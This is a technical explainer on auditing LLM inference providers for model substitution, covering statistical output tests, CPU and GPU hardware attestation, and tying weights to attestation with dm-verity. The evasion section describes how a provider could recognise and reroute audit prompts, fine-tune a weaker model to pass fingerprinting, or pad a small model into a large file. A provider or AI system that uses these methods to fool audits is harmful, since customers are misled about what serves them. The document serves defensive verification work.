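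Cai and colleagues got much weaker results when they applied the test to 8-bit copies. For smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the copy. For 70-billion-parameter models, it worked better at higher substitution rates, but when 20% of answers came from the copy, it flagged the provider hardly more often than it would have flagged an honest one. They estimated chance variation by shuffling answers between the two sets, a shortcut that Gao and colleagues warn can reduce power, which may partly explain the weaker results.

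Sending each prompt ten times is also conspicuous. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that sends each prompt only once:

1. The auditor sends 100 ordinary user prompts to the API and generates 100 answers to each prompt with the reference copy.
2. The reference model scores every answer. At each position it sorts all possible tokens from most to least likely and looks up the place of the token that the answer contains. The score is the average logarithm of those places, so a predictable answer has a low score.
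3. For each prompt, the auditor calculates the share of reference answers that score below the API's answer, breaking ties at random.
4. The auditor checks whether the 100 shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the API runs the same model, its answer is as likely to fall in one part of the ranking as in any other, so the shares should be even. A different model tends to produce answers that cluster, for example near the surprising end. To measure unevenness, the auditor sorts the n shares from smallest, r₍₁₎, to largest, r₍ₙ₎, and computes the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

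ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

The term (2i − 1)/(2n) is where the i-th share would lie if the spacing were perfectly even.

Zhu and colleagues compared their test with Model Equality Testing on quantised copies of three small models. The figures below are each test's power, averaged over all substitution rates from 0 to 100%. A test that detected substitution no more often than its 5% false-alarm rate would score about 0.05.

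| Model and substitute | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit copy | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit copy | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit copy | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit copy | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit copy | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit copy | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Neither test could reliably detect the 8-bit copies. The 1/r² rule also applies to the rank-based test, because the number of prompts it needs is provably inversely proportional to the squared distance between the two distributions of shares, and partial substitution shrinks that distance in proportion to r.

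The researchers also ran the tests on live services. The rank-based test flagged Llama 3.2 3B at two commercial providers in 96% and 99% of trials, but in only 9% when the researchers ran the same model themselves on a different type of GPU. For Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, Model Equality Testing flagged the model in every trial and the rank-based test in 19%. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. With the space restored, Model Equality Testing's rate fell to 21%. An auditor who relied on that test alone could have mistaken the missing space for a model swap.

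### Separating substitution from honest variation

A test sensitive enough to detect a rounded model will also detect many differences that have nothing to do with cheating, such as the missing space. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* compared providers of one open model in pairs, and its test distinguished 14 of the 15 pairs. The paper attributes this to real differences in quantisation and GPU routines, which is plausible, but it means that a positive result is weak evidence that a provider has broken a promise.

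Hidden instructions cause a similar problem. Many providers add their own system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the customer's message. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added such prompts to five open models without changing the weights. Model Equality Testing then wrongly reported a substitution in 67% of cases, and the rank-based test did so in 53%.

Wang and colleagues' own method, which had a false-alarm rate of 7%, ignores the text and uses the model's choice of tool. The auditor describes several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs with different names, and asks the model to schedule a meeting. Models have stable preferences among equivalent tools, and a system prompt affects these preferences less than it affects the wording of an answer. With 20 such situations, each repeated 50 times, Wang and colleagues distinguished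 all 630 pairs formed from 36 open models. The method works only for models that can call tools.

*API-TAIL* (October 2026) accounts for honest variation more directly, by using a pool of legitimate configurations. The idea is that an unusual but honest setting shifts all the answers together, while partial substitution adds a few odd-looking answers.

The auditor first runs every answer through a local copy of the advertised model and computes a score

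z(T) = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²).

Here sₜ is the surprisal of the token at position t (the negative logarithm of its probability), and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprisal of tokens sampled from the model at that position, all at temperature T. An answer typical of the model scores near zero.

The auditor doesn't know what temperature the provider used, so the second step is to find the value of T between 0.30 and 1.80 that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. This corrects for shifts that affect the whole batch. Finally, the auditor counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. To set the threshold, the auditor simulates honest audits under each configuration in the pool, finds the count that 95% of them stay within, and takes the highest of these values. For long answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was 5 out of 200, so the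 auditor raises the alarm if at least six answers still score above 3. If a provider diverts 10% of requests, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute.

TokenRhythm collected 143,955 answers from live services to test this, with Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B as the advertised models. It classed 26 endpoints as honest because the provider's documentation and a short check of the temperature setting gave no reason for doubt. Nobody inspected the machines, so an endpoint that secretly diverted a few requests could have passed as honest. The highest false-alarm rate on these 26 endpoints was 6.9%. When the company removed the settings that penalise repetition from its pool of configurations, the rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9% on short answers.

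To measure detection, the company mixed real answers from substitute models with answers from its own copy of the advertised model. These are the detection rates for Qwen3.8-27B with 200 requests and long answers:

| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a different family | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
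| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

At 10% substitution, the detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute, advertised model and answer length. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. This is a good result for a customer of an open model, and it shows that outputs can provide evidence of substitution.

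The substitute is the same model in the last two rows of the table, but the detection rate still depends heavily on who serves it. The method is also poor at detecting quantisation. Endpoints that openly served 4-bit weights almost always passed on short answers. On long answers, the four of these endpoints with the lowest alarm rates, all serving Qwen or Gemma models, stayed below 3%. Others reached 53%, and several of those also ignored the requested temperature.

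TokenRhythm gave Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test the same pool of legitimate configurations, and neither detected 10% substitution at all on short answers. The company adapted the rival tests itself and has an interest in the outcome. But its own method's detection rate also dropped to zero in three of four settings without the temperature adjustment, which suggests that having to tolerate so many legitimate configurations caused much of the problem.

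### Benchmarks, writing style and token probabilities

Customers are more likely to run a familiar benchmark than any of these tests. Benchmarks can expose a large downgrade, such as the 8B model in the earlier table, but they are nearly useless for detecting a good 8-bit copy. The MMLU scores of Llama 3 70B and its 8-bit copy differ by 0.33 points. By the same arithmetic, an auditor would need about 170,000 independent questions to detect this difference, even if every answer came from the copy, and MMLU has only about 14,000.

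On smaller benchmarks, noise can make a quantised copy score higher than the original. In the tests by Cai and colleagues, the 8-bit copy of the 70B model scored 33.2% on graduate-level science questions, while the original scored 29.6%. Gemma 2 9B lost 2.3 points on grade-school mathematics after quantisation, but the original's score varied by about as much from run to run.

The researchers also trained classifiers to tell each original model from its 8-bit copy by writing style, using 10,000 answers from each. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% for unrelated models and 80% for larger and smaller models from one series. Style can therefore help to identify a different model, but not an 8-bit copy of the same model.

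Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. These contain much more information than the text alone, because a small change in the weights alters them even when the chosen token stays the same. Cai and colleagues consider comparing log-probabilities the strongest software-based check, but they found that the values also differ somewhat between H100 and A100 GPUs and between versions of the serving software. An auditor therefore has to allow some tolerance, and a carefully quantised copy of the model might stay within it. In March 2025, four of the eleven services that Cai and colleagues surveyed returned no log-probabilities, and the other seven returned them for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position.

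### Models without published weights

The rank-based test and *API-TAIL* both need the model's weights because they score the answers with a local copy. For a closed model sold by a reseller, the developer's official API has to replace the local copy.

This works well when the substitute is a different model. Using obscure factual questions, *KBF* detected all 155 substitutions across 16 commercial endpoints that would have saved a reseller money. It raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of an endpoint with itself. Wang and colleagues distinguished all 36 pairs of nine closed OpenAI models by the tools the models chose.

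*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* uses even simpler questions. The auditor repeatedly asks the endpoint to pick a letter, number or colour from a short list, then compares the frequency of each answer with its frequency at the official service. The paper reports high detection rates across 240 combinations of advertised model and substitute, using five such questions and 250 requests. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models priced. For some models, though, a minor change to the system prompt or the sampling settings was enough to trigger a detection.

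All these comparisons use the official service as the standard, so they cannot detect when the developer itself serves a cheaper model. An auditor can save answers and later test whether the service has changed, as Gao and colleagues suggest, but this cannot detect a model that was wrong from the start, and any change it does detect may be an ordinary update.

### Evasion and the scope of a verdict

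The arithmetic so far assumes that the provider treats an auditor's requests like anyone else's. Suppose it diverts every ordinary request to a cheaper model but recognises 90% of test requests and answers those with the advertised model. The auditor then sees r = 0.1 although customers get r = 1, and needs ten to a hundred times as many queries. If the provider recognises every test request, the auditor cannot detect the substitution with any number of queries.

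Some tests are easy for a provider to recognise, because few customers ask for eight random digits 80 times in a row. The rank-based test and *API-TAIL* are harder to spot because they use ordinary prompts and send each one once. However, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their method against a provider that knows how it works. Such a provider could reroute the prompts most likely to give unusual ranks. A provider might also alter the substitute model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites research in which a weaker model was fine-tuned to pass fingerprinting audits.

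Customers' best countermeasure is probably to audit with prompts from their own work, spread over time and mixed with normal traffic. To evade this audit, a provider would have to use the promised model for much of its real traffic, which would reduce its savings.

An audit's result also applies only to the period when the auditor collected answers from the endpoint. The intruder's swap at Prime Intellect lasted a little over two days, so a weekly audit could have missed it. If the requests go through a router, the auditor also has to send them all to one provider, or the sample will mix answers from several companies.

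Even a correct audit of an endpoint doesn't show which model wrote a particular answer. Suppose an audit finds that a provider diverts 10% of requests to a substitute model, and that 40% of the substitute's answers contain a recognisable sign of their origin. If a customer finds no such sign in an answer, the probability that the substitute wrote it falls only from 10% to about 6%. An answer that looks odd may still come from the advertised model under an unusual setting, and most ordinary prompts have no reference answers for comparison. A customer who needs to know which model wrote a particular medical summary or legal draft therefore needs evidence supplied with that answer.

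## What a hardware attestation proves

An attestation quote shows that a genuine chip started particular software inside a TEE. On its own, it does not show which model the software then loaded, because the weights are normally loaded after the hardware has taken its measurements.

### Attestation on an Intel processor

Providers usually run the serving program in a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that encloses a whole operating system and its programs. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX).

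Measurement begins before the virtual machine starts. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) explains that each virtual machine has a launch register called MRTD. The TDX module, which is Intel software running in a reserved mode of the processor, writes to this register. As the host loads the initial memory contents, mainly the firmware that will start the operating system, the module adds their hashes to MRTD. It then closes the register, and nothing can change it while the virtual machine exists.

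Four run-time measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, record what the machine loads next. Software inside the virtual machine cannot write a value of its choice to them. It can only extend them:

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the new item)

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings. The result depends on every item and on their order, so a program that starts later cannot erase the record of an earlier one. The firmware records its configuration in RTMR0, and the operating system's kernel, boot parameters and initial file system in RTMR1. RTMR2 is for applications, and RTMR3 is left free.

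To produce a quote, the machine goes through four steps:

1. A program in the virtual machine gives the TDX module up to 64 bytes of data, known as REPORTDATA. This is typically a nonce from the verifier, the hash of a public key, or both.
2. The processor creates a report with the register values and REPORTDATA, in a form that only software on the same machine can check.
3. The quoting enclave, an Intel program that runs under the company's older SGX protection, checks the report and signs it. The signed report is the quote.
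4. The quoting enclave attaches certificates for its signing key. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a second Intel enclave certifies that key with another key that belongs to the individual processor, and Intel certifies the processor's key. The chain ends at Intel's certificate authority.

The TDX module copies REPORTDATA into the report without checking whether it is true, so anyone relying on that field must trust the software that filled it in. A program could put the hash of a 70-billion-parameter model there while running a smaller one, and the quote would still be valid.

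The verifier follows the certificates up to Intel and checks that Intel has not revoked any of them, that the processor has current security patches, and that debugging is off. It then looks for its nonce and compares the registers with reference values, which are the published hashes of the software the customer expects.

AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, works in much the same way:

| Purpose | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
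|---|---|---|
| Hash of the initial memory | MRTD | Launch measurement |
| Hashes of software loaded later | RTMR0 to RTMR3 | Registers of a virtual TPM (a software version of a standard security chip), if the machine has one |
| Data from the software inside | REPORTDATA | Report data field |
| Signer | Quoting enclave | A security processor built into the chip |
| End of the certificate chain | Intel | AMD |

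### Attestation of the GPU

A CPU quote does not cover the GPU, which does most of the computation. Nvidia's GPUs supply their own evidence, but Nvidia has published little about the process. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) therefore reconstructs it on an H100 by intercepting communication between the chip and its driver.

Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware. It also derives an attestation key from a built-in secret and measurements of that firmware. The device identity key then signs a certificate for the attestation key.

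A verifier program in the confidential virtual machine collects the five certificates that connect the attestation key to Nvidia. It uses its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, in case a compromised driver supplies a false one, and checks with an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the others. It also sends the GPU a nonce. The GPU includes the nonce in its report and signs the report with the attestation key (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026, *ENCLAVEX*).

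The report identifies the driver and firmware versions and contains 64 measurement records, which are hashes of components such as firmware and configuration. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed reference values for those versions and compares them with the records. If they match, the virtual machine's user can switch the GPU to its ready state. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that the GPU runs programs only after this check succeeds.

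The evidence must also show that the GPU is in confidential mode, which takes effect when the GPU resets. A firewall in the chip then blocks the host from the protected part of the GPU's memory and from most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading about 4.2 million register addresses from the host. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 addresses still returned values, and Nvidia has not documented what those values mean. The researchers also found that the host could alter the pointers that keep administrative commands to the GPU in order. The host could not change the encrypted commands, but it might be able to repeat, reorder or drop them.

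### Joining the two kinds of evidence

A genuine CPU quote and a genuine GPU report can come from different machines. A provider could run a protected virtual machine without a GPU in one building and a protected GPU in another, and present evidence from both. Sending the same nonce to both machines would not reveal this, because each can respond to it.

Software links the CPU's attestation to the GPU's. The program that challenges the GPU runs inside the confidential virtual machine, so the CPU's measurements can cover it. The GPU driver also runs there and negotiates encryption keys directly with the GPU. If the measured software serves customers only after the GPU has passed its check, a valid CPU quote is also indirect evidence about the GPU.

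Customers can also have an outside service check the GPU evidence. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two arrangements for the company's encrypted model hosting. On AMD machines, a proxy on the customer's side sends a nonce, receives the raw evidence and checks the CPU part against AMD's certificates. For the GPU part, it uses Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values and signs a verdict. On Intel machines, Intel's Trust Authority service checks the evidence and issues a signed token that expires after a few minutes, so the proxy only has to check the token.

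In both arrangements, the virtual machine generates an encryption key pair and has the hardware include the public key in the signed evidence. The proxy encrypts each request with that key, so a host that intercepts the connection cannot read the request.

Using Nvidia's service adds little to what the customer already has to trust, since the GPU's keys and reference values come from Nvidia. Relying on Intel Trust Authority requires more added trust, because the customer no longer checks the evidence directly. Intel offers quotes from the service's own enclaves to show that the service ran unmodified code.

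### From Hopper to Blackwell

Nvidia's Hopper GPUs (H100 and H200) and their Blackwell successors (B200 and B300) protect their main memory in similar ways. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the model weights are stored there unencrypted, and access controls keep outsiders from reading them. The GPU needs the weights for every token, and encrypting them would slow it down too much. An attacker who could probe the memory inside the chip package might still read the weights, and Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what the protection covers.

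The connections between GPUs, which matter for models too large to fit on one GPU, have changed more. On Hopper, a customer who wants several protected GPUs gets a whole server, with eight GPUs and four switches assigned to one virtual machine. Attestation covers the GPUs and the switches, but the traffic between GPUs over NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection, is unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts this traffic for up to eight GPUs. Nvidia's next generation is meant to support a single protected domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

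Blackwell servers can also divide their GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight for different customers, who share the switches. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran two such groups at once on a B300 server, and each virtual machine detected only its own two GPUs. However, a program on the host sets the routes through the switches, and customers cannot verify that program or its routing tables through attestation. Someone who rents part of a server therefore still has to trust the host to set those routes correctly.

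### A genuine quote with the wrong model

This evidence need not depend on the model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes attestation as providing a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. The weights are usually not part of that software, and the serving program reads them from disk once it is running. When Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B into a confidential B300, the launch measurement was complete before vLLM's default loader started, and the loader then took 287 seconds to move the 59 gigabytes of weights.

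Suppose a provider builds a virtual machine whose start-up command makes vLLM load whatever model is in a certain folder and report its name as "Llama 3.3 70B". The provider starts two copies, one with the 70-billion-parameter model on its disk and one with an 8-billion-parameter model. The CPU measurements match because the firmware, kernel, boot parameters and serving program are identical. The GPU measurements match because the GPUs have the same firmware and settings. Both machines therefore produce genuine evidence that matches all the reference values, even though the second serves the wrong model.

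Adding the model's name to the boot parameters would not help, because the hardware would measure only the name, not the contents of the files. The measured software has to check the files itself, for example by comparing their hashes with values fixed at launch.

An operator may also be able to change the model after launch. Many providers manage their servers with Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a cluster. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine. Their concern was stolen data, but an administrator with this access could also restart the serving program with different weights without changing MRTD. Their system adds a kernel module that hashes the running application, and releases decryption keys only if the hash matches an approved value. A simpler precaution is to leave remote command-line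 access out of the measured software.

Protecting a customer's data and proving which model processed it are separate goals. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) treats letting the customer verify the workload as a beneficial but optional addition to confidentiality. Without it, outsiders still cannot read the prompts, but the customer has to trust the model's owner. A customer worried about a downgrade needs this verification, because a provider can keep a prompt private and still answer it with a cheaper model.

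### Why the source code matters

A measurement is useful only to a customer who knows what software it identifies. If the provider publishes a reference value but keeps the code private, a match shows only that the machine runs the program the provider chose. That program could forward every prompt to a cheaper machine outside the TEE.

If the source code is public, outsiders can check it for this kind of behaviour. But the hardware measures the compiled program, and compiling the same source twice often produces different files. Build tools may insert the current time or a folder name, or download a newer version of a library. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the source gets identical files and can calculate the same hash. A reviewer can then check that the measurement in a quote matches the code they have read.

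Cohere says it publishes the source of its virtual machine image and serving software and builds them reproducibly. It publishes a digitally signed list of accepted measurements. For AMD machines, the customer's proxy checks that the signature ties the release to a public log, which makes it harder to give one customer a different list without anyone noticing. Every software update changes the measurements, so the company has to publish a new list each time. Someone independent also has to rebuild and review each new version for the check to remain useful.

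Customers cannot do the same for the GPU's firmware. Most of the code behind Nvidia's confidential mode is closed, as Gu and colleagues note, so outsiders have to accept the reference values that Nvidia signs. Relying on Nvidia is probably acceptable when defending against a downgrade attack by the provider, since Nvidia has no obvious reason to help a provider pass off a cheaper model.

### What the protection costs

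According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to individual requests. Confidential mode does slow inference, by about 1% to more than 60% in published measurements.

The delays come from communication between the CPU and the GPU, not from calculations inside the GPU. Yin and Wang's B300 multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the software encrypts data into a shared staging area, called a bounce buffer, which the GPU reads. Blackwell supports a direct encrypted connection that would avoid this step, but the CPU and drivers must support it too, and Asad and Grunseid's test system did not yet have that support.

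Sending commands to the GPU takes longer too. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid measured 15.7 microseconds per command in confidential mode and 3.45 in normal mode, a difference of about 12. For a 9-billion-parameter model, vLLM sent about 185 commands in each step, in which every open request gets one more token. This predicts a delay of

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds per step.

The measured time per step rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79, so the extra command time accounts for almost all of the slowdown.

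Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on one H100 rented from Google Cloud. In confidential mode, output fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second for Mistral-7B at 10 requests per second, and from 994 to 820 for Qwen3-30B-A3B at 5 requests per second. These are losses of 15.0% and 17.5%. The paper reports 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the lower, confidential figure. The first token also took 22% and 28% longer to arrive. The researchers had switched off Secure Boot, which checks signatures on the software that starts the machine, so they do not claim that the configuration was fully secure.

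An earlier study, *Confidential LLM Inference* by Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), found smaller losses on the H100. The table compares these results with others from 2026, all relative to normal speed:

| Study | GPU and serving software | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama 2 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B; Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.0%; 17.5% |
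| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, TensorRT-LLM | Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit | 35–63% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300, vLLM | Four models with 26 to 35 billion parameters | 13–28% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard SGLang | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, modified SGLang | Qwen2.5-72B, 4-bit | About 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, modified SGLang | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% |
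| Nvidia | B300 server, modified SGLang | Qwen3.5-397B, 8-bit | 1.0–7.5% |

The serving software explains much of the spread. Standard SGLang, an open serving program like vLLM, is designed to prepare the next step while the previous token is still being transferred from the GPU. In confidential mode, it has to wait for that transfer, which leaves the GPU idle. The modified version uses a separate worker to wait for the transfer. In vLLM, Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the loss on one model by turning off one scheduling option.

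The number of simultaneous requests also matters, because a busy server spreads the fixed delays over more answers. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports that the time between tokens on unmodified vLLM rose by about 30% on busy servers and by more than 100% on quiet ones. In Schambach and colleagues' test, the loss fell from 63% with one request at a time to 35% with 64, which is still far more than the 3% in Cai and colleagues' similar test on an H100. Schambach and colleagues' newer test used 8-bit weights on a faster GPU, so the fixed delays took up a larger share of each step, but this seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

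Encrypting the traffic between GPUs adds overhead that better software cannot remove. Asad and Grunseid found that it slowed direct copies between B200s by 11 to 18%. The GPUs exchange the most data while reading the prompt, so encryption slows requests with short answers proportionally more. In one series of tests on eight GPUs, performance fell by 14% for answers of 256 tokens and by 1% for answers of 2,048 tokens.

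Nvidia benefits from low overhead figures, and several of the other researchers work for companies that provide confidential computing services. Many of the results come from single runs. Still, the tests on modified software agree fairly well, and they suggest that a provider with a well-configured server would lose a few percent of its throughput by offering attestation, which is small compared with what a downgrade can save.

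## Tying the model weights to the attestation

A launch measurement can cover weights that the serving program loads later, provided the measured software includes the expected hash of the weights and code that rejects any file that doesn't match it. A customer who recognises the measurement knows that the machine started with that hash and code, so any model it loads must be the expected one.

Tinfoil keeps one virtual machine image and attaches the model weights as a separate disk, using a tool called Modelwrap that it described in February 2026 and again, in an updated version, in June. Putting the weights inside the image would be simpler, but Tinfoil decided against it because most of the image is the same for every model.

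### How Modelwrap works

1. The operator names a model on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish weights, and specifies one exact version. Modelwrap downloads the files, compares them with Hugging Face's checksums and arranges the folders in a standard way.
2. Modelwrap packs the files into a read-only disk image. The image contains the model's configuration files as well as its weights.
3. A standard Linux tool builds a Merkle tree over the image's 4-kilobyte blocks and outputs the root hash, which is the weight commitment.
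4. The operator adds the root hash to the kernel command line, the list of boot parameters that the CPU's measurements cover. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes an extra link in the current system: the command line holds the hash of a configuration file, and that file holds the root hash.
5. When the machine starts, a boot program compares the configuration file with the hash on the command line. It then attaches the weight disk through dm-verity, a part of the Linux kernel that checks every disk read against a Merkle tree.
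6. The serving program starts and reads the weights. If a block matches, dm-verity passes it on. If not, dm-verity returns a read error.

Because the check happens in the kernel, vLLM needs no changes. Android phones have used dm-verity to protect their system software since 2013.

Suppose the host changes one bit in a 140-gigabyte image. When vLLM reads the block containing that bit, dm-verity computes the block's hash, finds that it differs from the one stored in the tree, and returns an error instead of the altered block.

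The host also controls the part of the disk that stores the tree, so it could replace the stored hash with the hash of the altered block. But the stored hashes sit in blocks of their own, and the edited block no longer matches its hash one level up. The host can correct the hashes all the way up the tree, but the root hash will then differ from the one in the configuration file. If it edits that file too, the boot check fails the next time the machine starts. If it also changes the command line to match, the measurement changes, and the customer can see this in the quote. The host can therefore stop the model from loading but cannot replace it with another.

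The host could also edit the data about the tree, which a disk of this kind normally keeps in a header. The header gives the block size, the data size and the salt (an extra value mixed into each hash). Since version 0.2.1 of Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026), released in July, the protected machine has ignored the header. It takes the data size from the attested configuration, derives the salt from the model's name and version, and uses fixed values for the rest.

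All the published performance figures are Tinfoil's own, from tests on three models. The tree added about 0.8% to the size of the image, as calculated. Building the image took 5 seconds for a 549-megabyte model, about 4 minutes for GPT-OSS-120B (183 gigabytes) and over 13 minutes for Kimi K2 (554 gigabytes), but the operator does this only once per version. Reading all the files from a fast disk took about 80% longer with the check on. This slows the server's startup but not its answers, because dm-verity isn't used once the weights are in the GPU's memory. Tinfoil expects changes in Linux 6.19 to speed up these reads by roughly 35%.

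### Checking the files before loading them

Another design checks the model files once, before the serving program can open them. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, a system mainly for recording any user data that leaves a protected AI service. CORDE's attested container image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) contains the expected model version and a hash of each file. A start-up program compares the downloaded weights, tokenizer and configuration with those hashes, and the serving program, vLLM, can load the model only if they match.

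This is easier to set up than a verified disk, but it leaves a gap between the check and the load. If the host controls the disk that holds the files, it can supply the right file for the check and a different one when the serving program opens the same path. Tinfoil gives this as its reason for not relying on signed model files. CORDE's inference containers keep temporary files in memory, where the host cannot change them, so a model stored there would be safe from this swap.

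*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) closes the gap by opening the file only once. The loader reads the weights into protected memory, hashes them there and passes the same bytes to the inference engine. It does the same with the tokenizer and configuration files. In tests with three models, the component that receives the model package rejected a wrong identifier, a wrong hash, a wrong key and a wrong file size for each model. The drawback is that the operator needs a special loader, whereas dm-verity works with unmodified serving software.

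Any start-up check must also fail safely. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) proposes checking a model's signature or hash after download and blocking start-up if anything goes wrong, including a missing signature or a crash of the checking program. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the storage could bypass the check by deleting the signature. Blocking start-up does let the same attacker keep the server from running, which the paper describes as the right trade-off.

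### Reporting the hash in the quote

The measured software can also accept any weights and report which ones it loaded. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes an open-source server that hashes the weights it is given and writes the hash into the attestation evidence, for example into REPORTDATA or a run-time register. The customer can rely on this hash after reviewing the measured server's code.

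BlindLlama's *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)* describes an earlier service that recorded hashes of its server code and model weights in the registers of a security chip.

With this design, the operator can use the same measured server for many models, since only the reported hash changes. But the customer has to check both the measurement and the hash. A program that checks only the measurement will accept a server that has loaded the wrong model and correctly reported its hash. With Modelwrap, by contrast, the wrong weights either fail to load or require a different configuration, which changes the measurement.

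The choice of field matters if the server can load another model later. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the software hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses that hash in every attestation. If the weights changed after that, the evidence would still contain the old hash unless the software computed a new one. A run-time register is safer in this respect because loading a second model cannot erase the record of the first.

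### What a customer can check for an open model

For an open model, the customer can compute the expected hash without relying on the provider. Tinfoil's *Model weights* explains that the root hash depends only on the exact model version and a numbered specification of how Modelwrap lays out the files. The operator publishes both in the configuration file, so anyone can run Modelwrap on the same version and compare the hashes. By default, the tool runs in a container with fixed versions of the packing software, which keeps the hash reproducible.

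If the root hash matches and the quote covers it, the machine read its weights from the published files. This rules out a smaller model, an older release, a ready-made 4-bit copy and modified weights such as those in the Prime Intellect incident.

However, the customer's software may not check for one fixed version. Tinfoil's public service sends requests through a router that runs in its own TEE and checks the machines behind it. The router's measured code assigns each model name to one public code repository, and Tinfoil cannot change that assignment without changing the router's measurement. But the router accepts the repository's latest release, so Tinfoil could publish one with newer weights and the router would switch to it without any check failing. The expected measurements for every release go into a public log that nobody can edit afterwards, so anyone who looked could see the change.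 A customer who needs one exact version should therefore also look up the release and measurement that the router lists for the model.

### What remains for a closed model

For a closed model, a matching hash shows only that the weights have stayed the same. Comparing hashes is still enough to reveal a reseller's swap if the developer publishes the hash and the reseller offers attestation. Modelwrap supports private weights and can encrypt the disk. The developer then gives the key only to a machine that has passed attestation.

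Even a very large file of private weights may contain a poor model. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) examines mathematical proofs of inference in which the customer knows the model's architecture and a commitment to its private weights. A provider can embed a much smaller model in a large one and fill the rest with zeros and other simple values, so that the large model behaves like the small one. The attack targets those proofs, but a hash in an attestation quote has the same limitation, since a 140-gigabyte file of mostly useless numbers still has a valid hash.

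Imamura's proposal is to attach a test result to the hidden file. It works in three steps:

1. The developer gives the weights to an audit program in a TEE. The program hashes them, runs a test such as a benchmark and obtains a quote that serves as a certificate.
2. The provider's server, running in another TEE, hashes the weights it loads and reports the hash in its own quote.
3. The customer checks both quotes, confirms that each measurement belongs to software that outsiders can inspect, and compares the two weight hashes.

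In simplified form, the certificate's data field contains H(d), where

d = (hash of the weights, audit configuration, result).

If the hashes match, the server has loaded the file that produced the test result, and the customer learns this without seeing the weights. The certificate needs no nonce because it records a finished test, and the customer can check any number of servers against it. If the chip manufacturer later withdraws trust in the firmware that produced the certificate, the developer has to repeat the test on updated hardware.

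Such a certificate could help against a downgrade, since a much smaller model should score lower on a demanding benchmark. But the developer can run many audits and publish only the favourable ones, so Imamura recommends that customers specify the test they require. The developer could also train a small model on the questions of a known benchmark, and the certificate would accurately report its high score.

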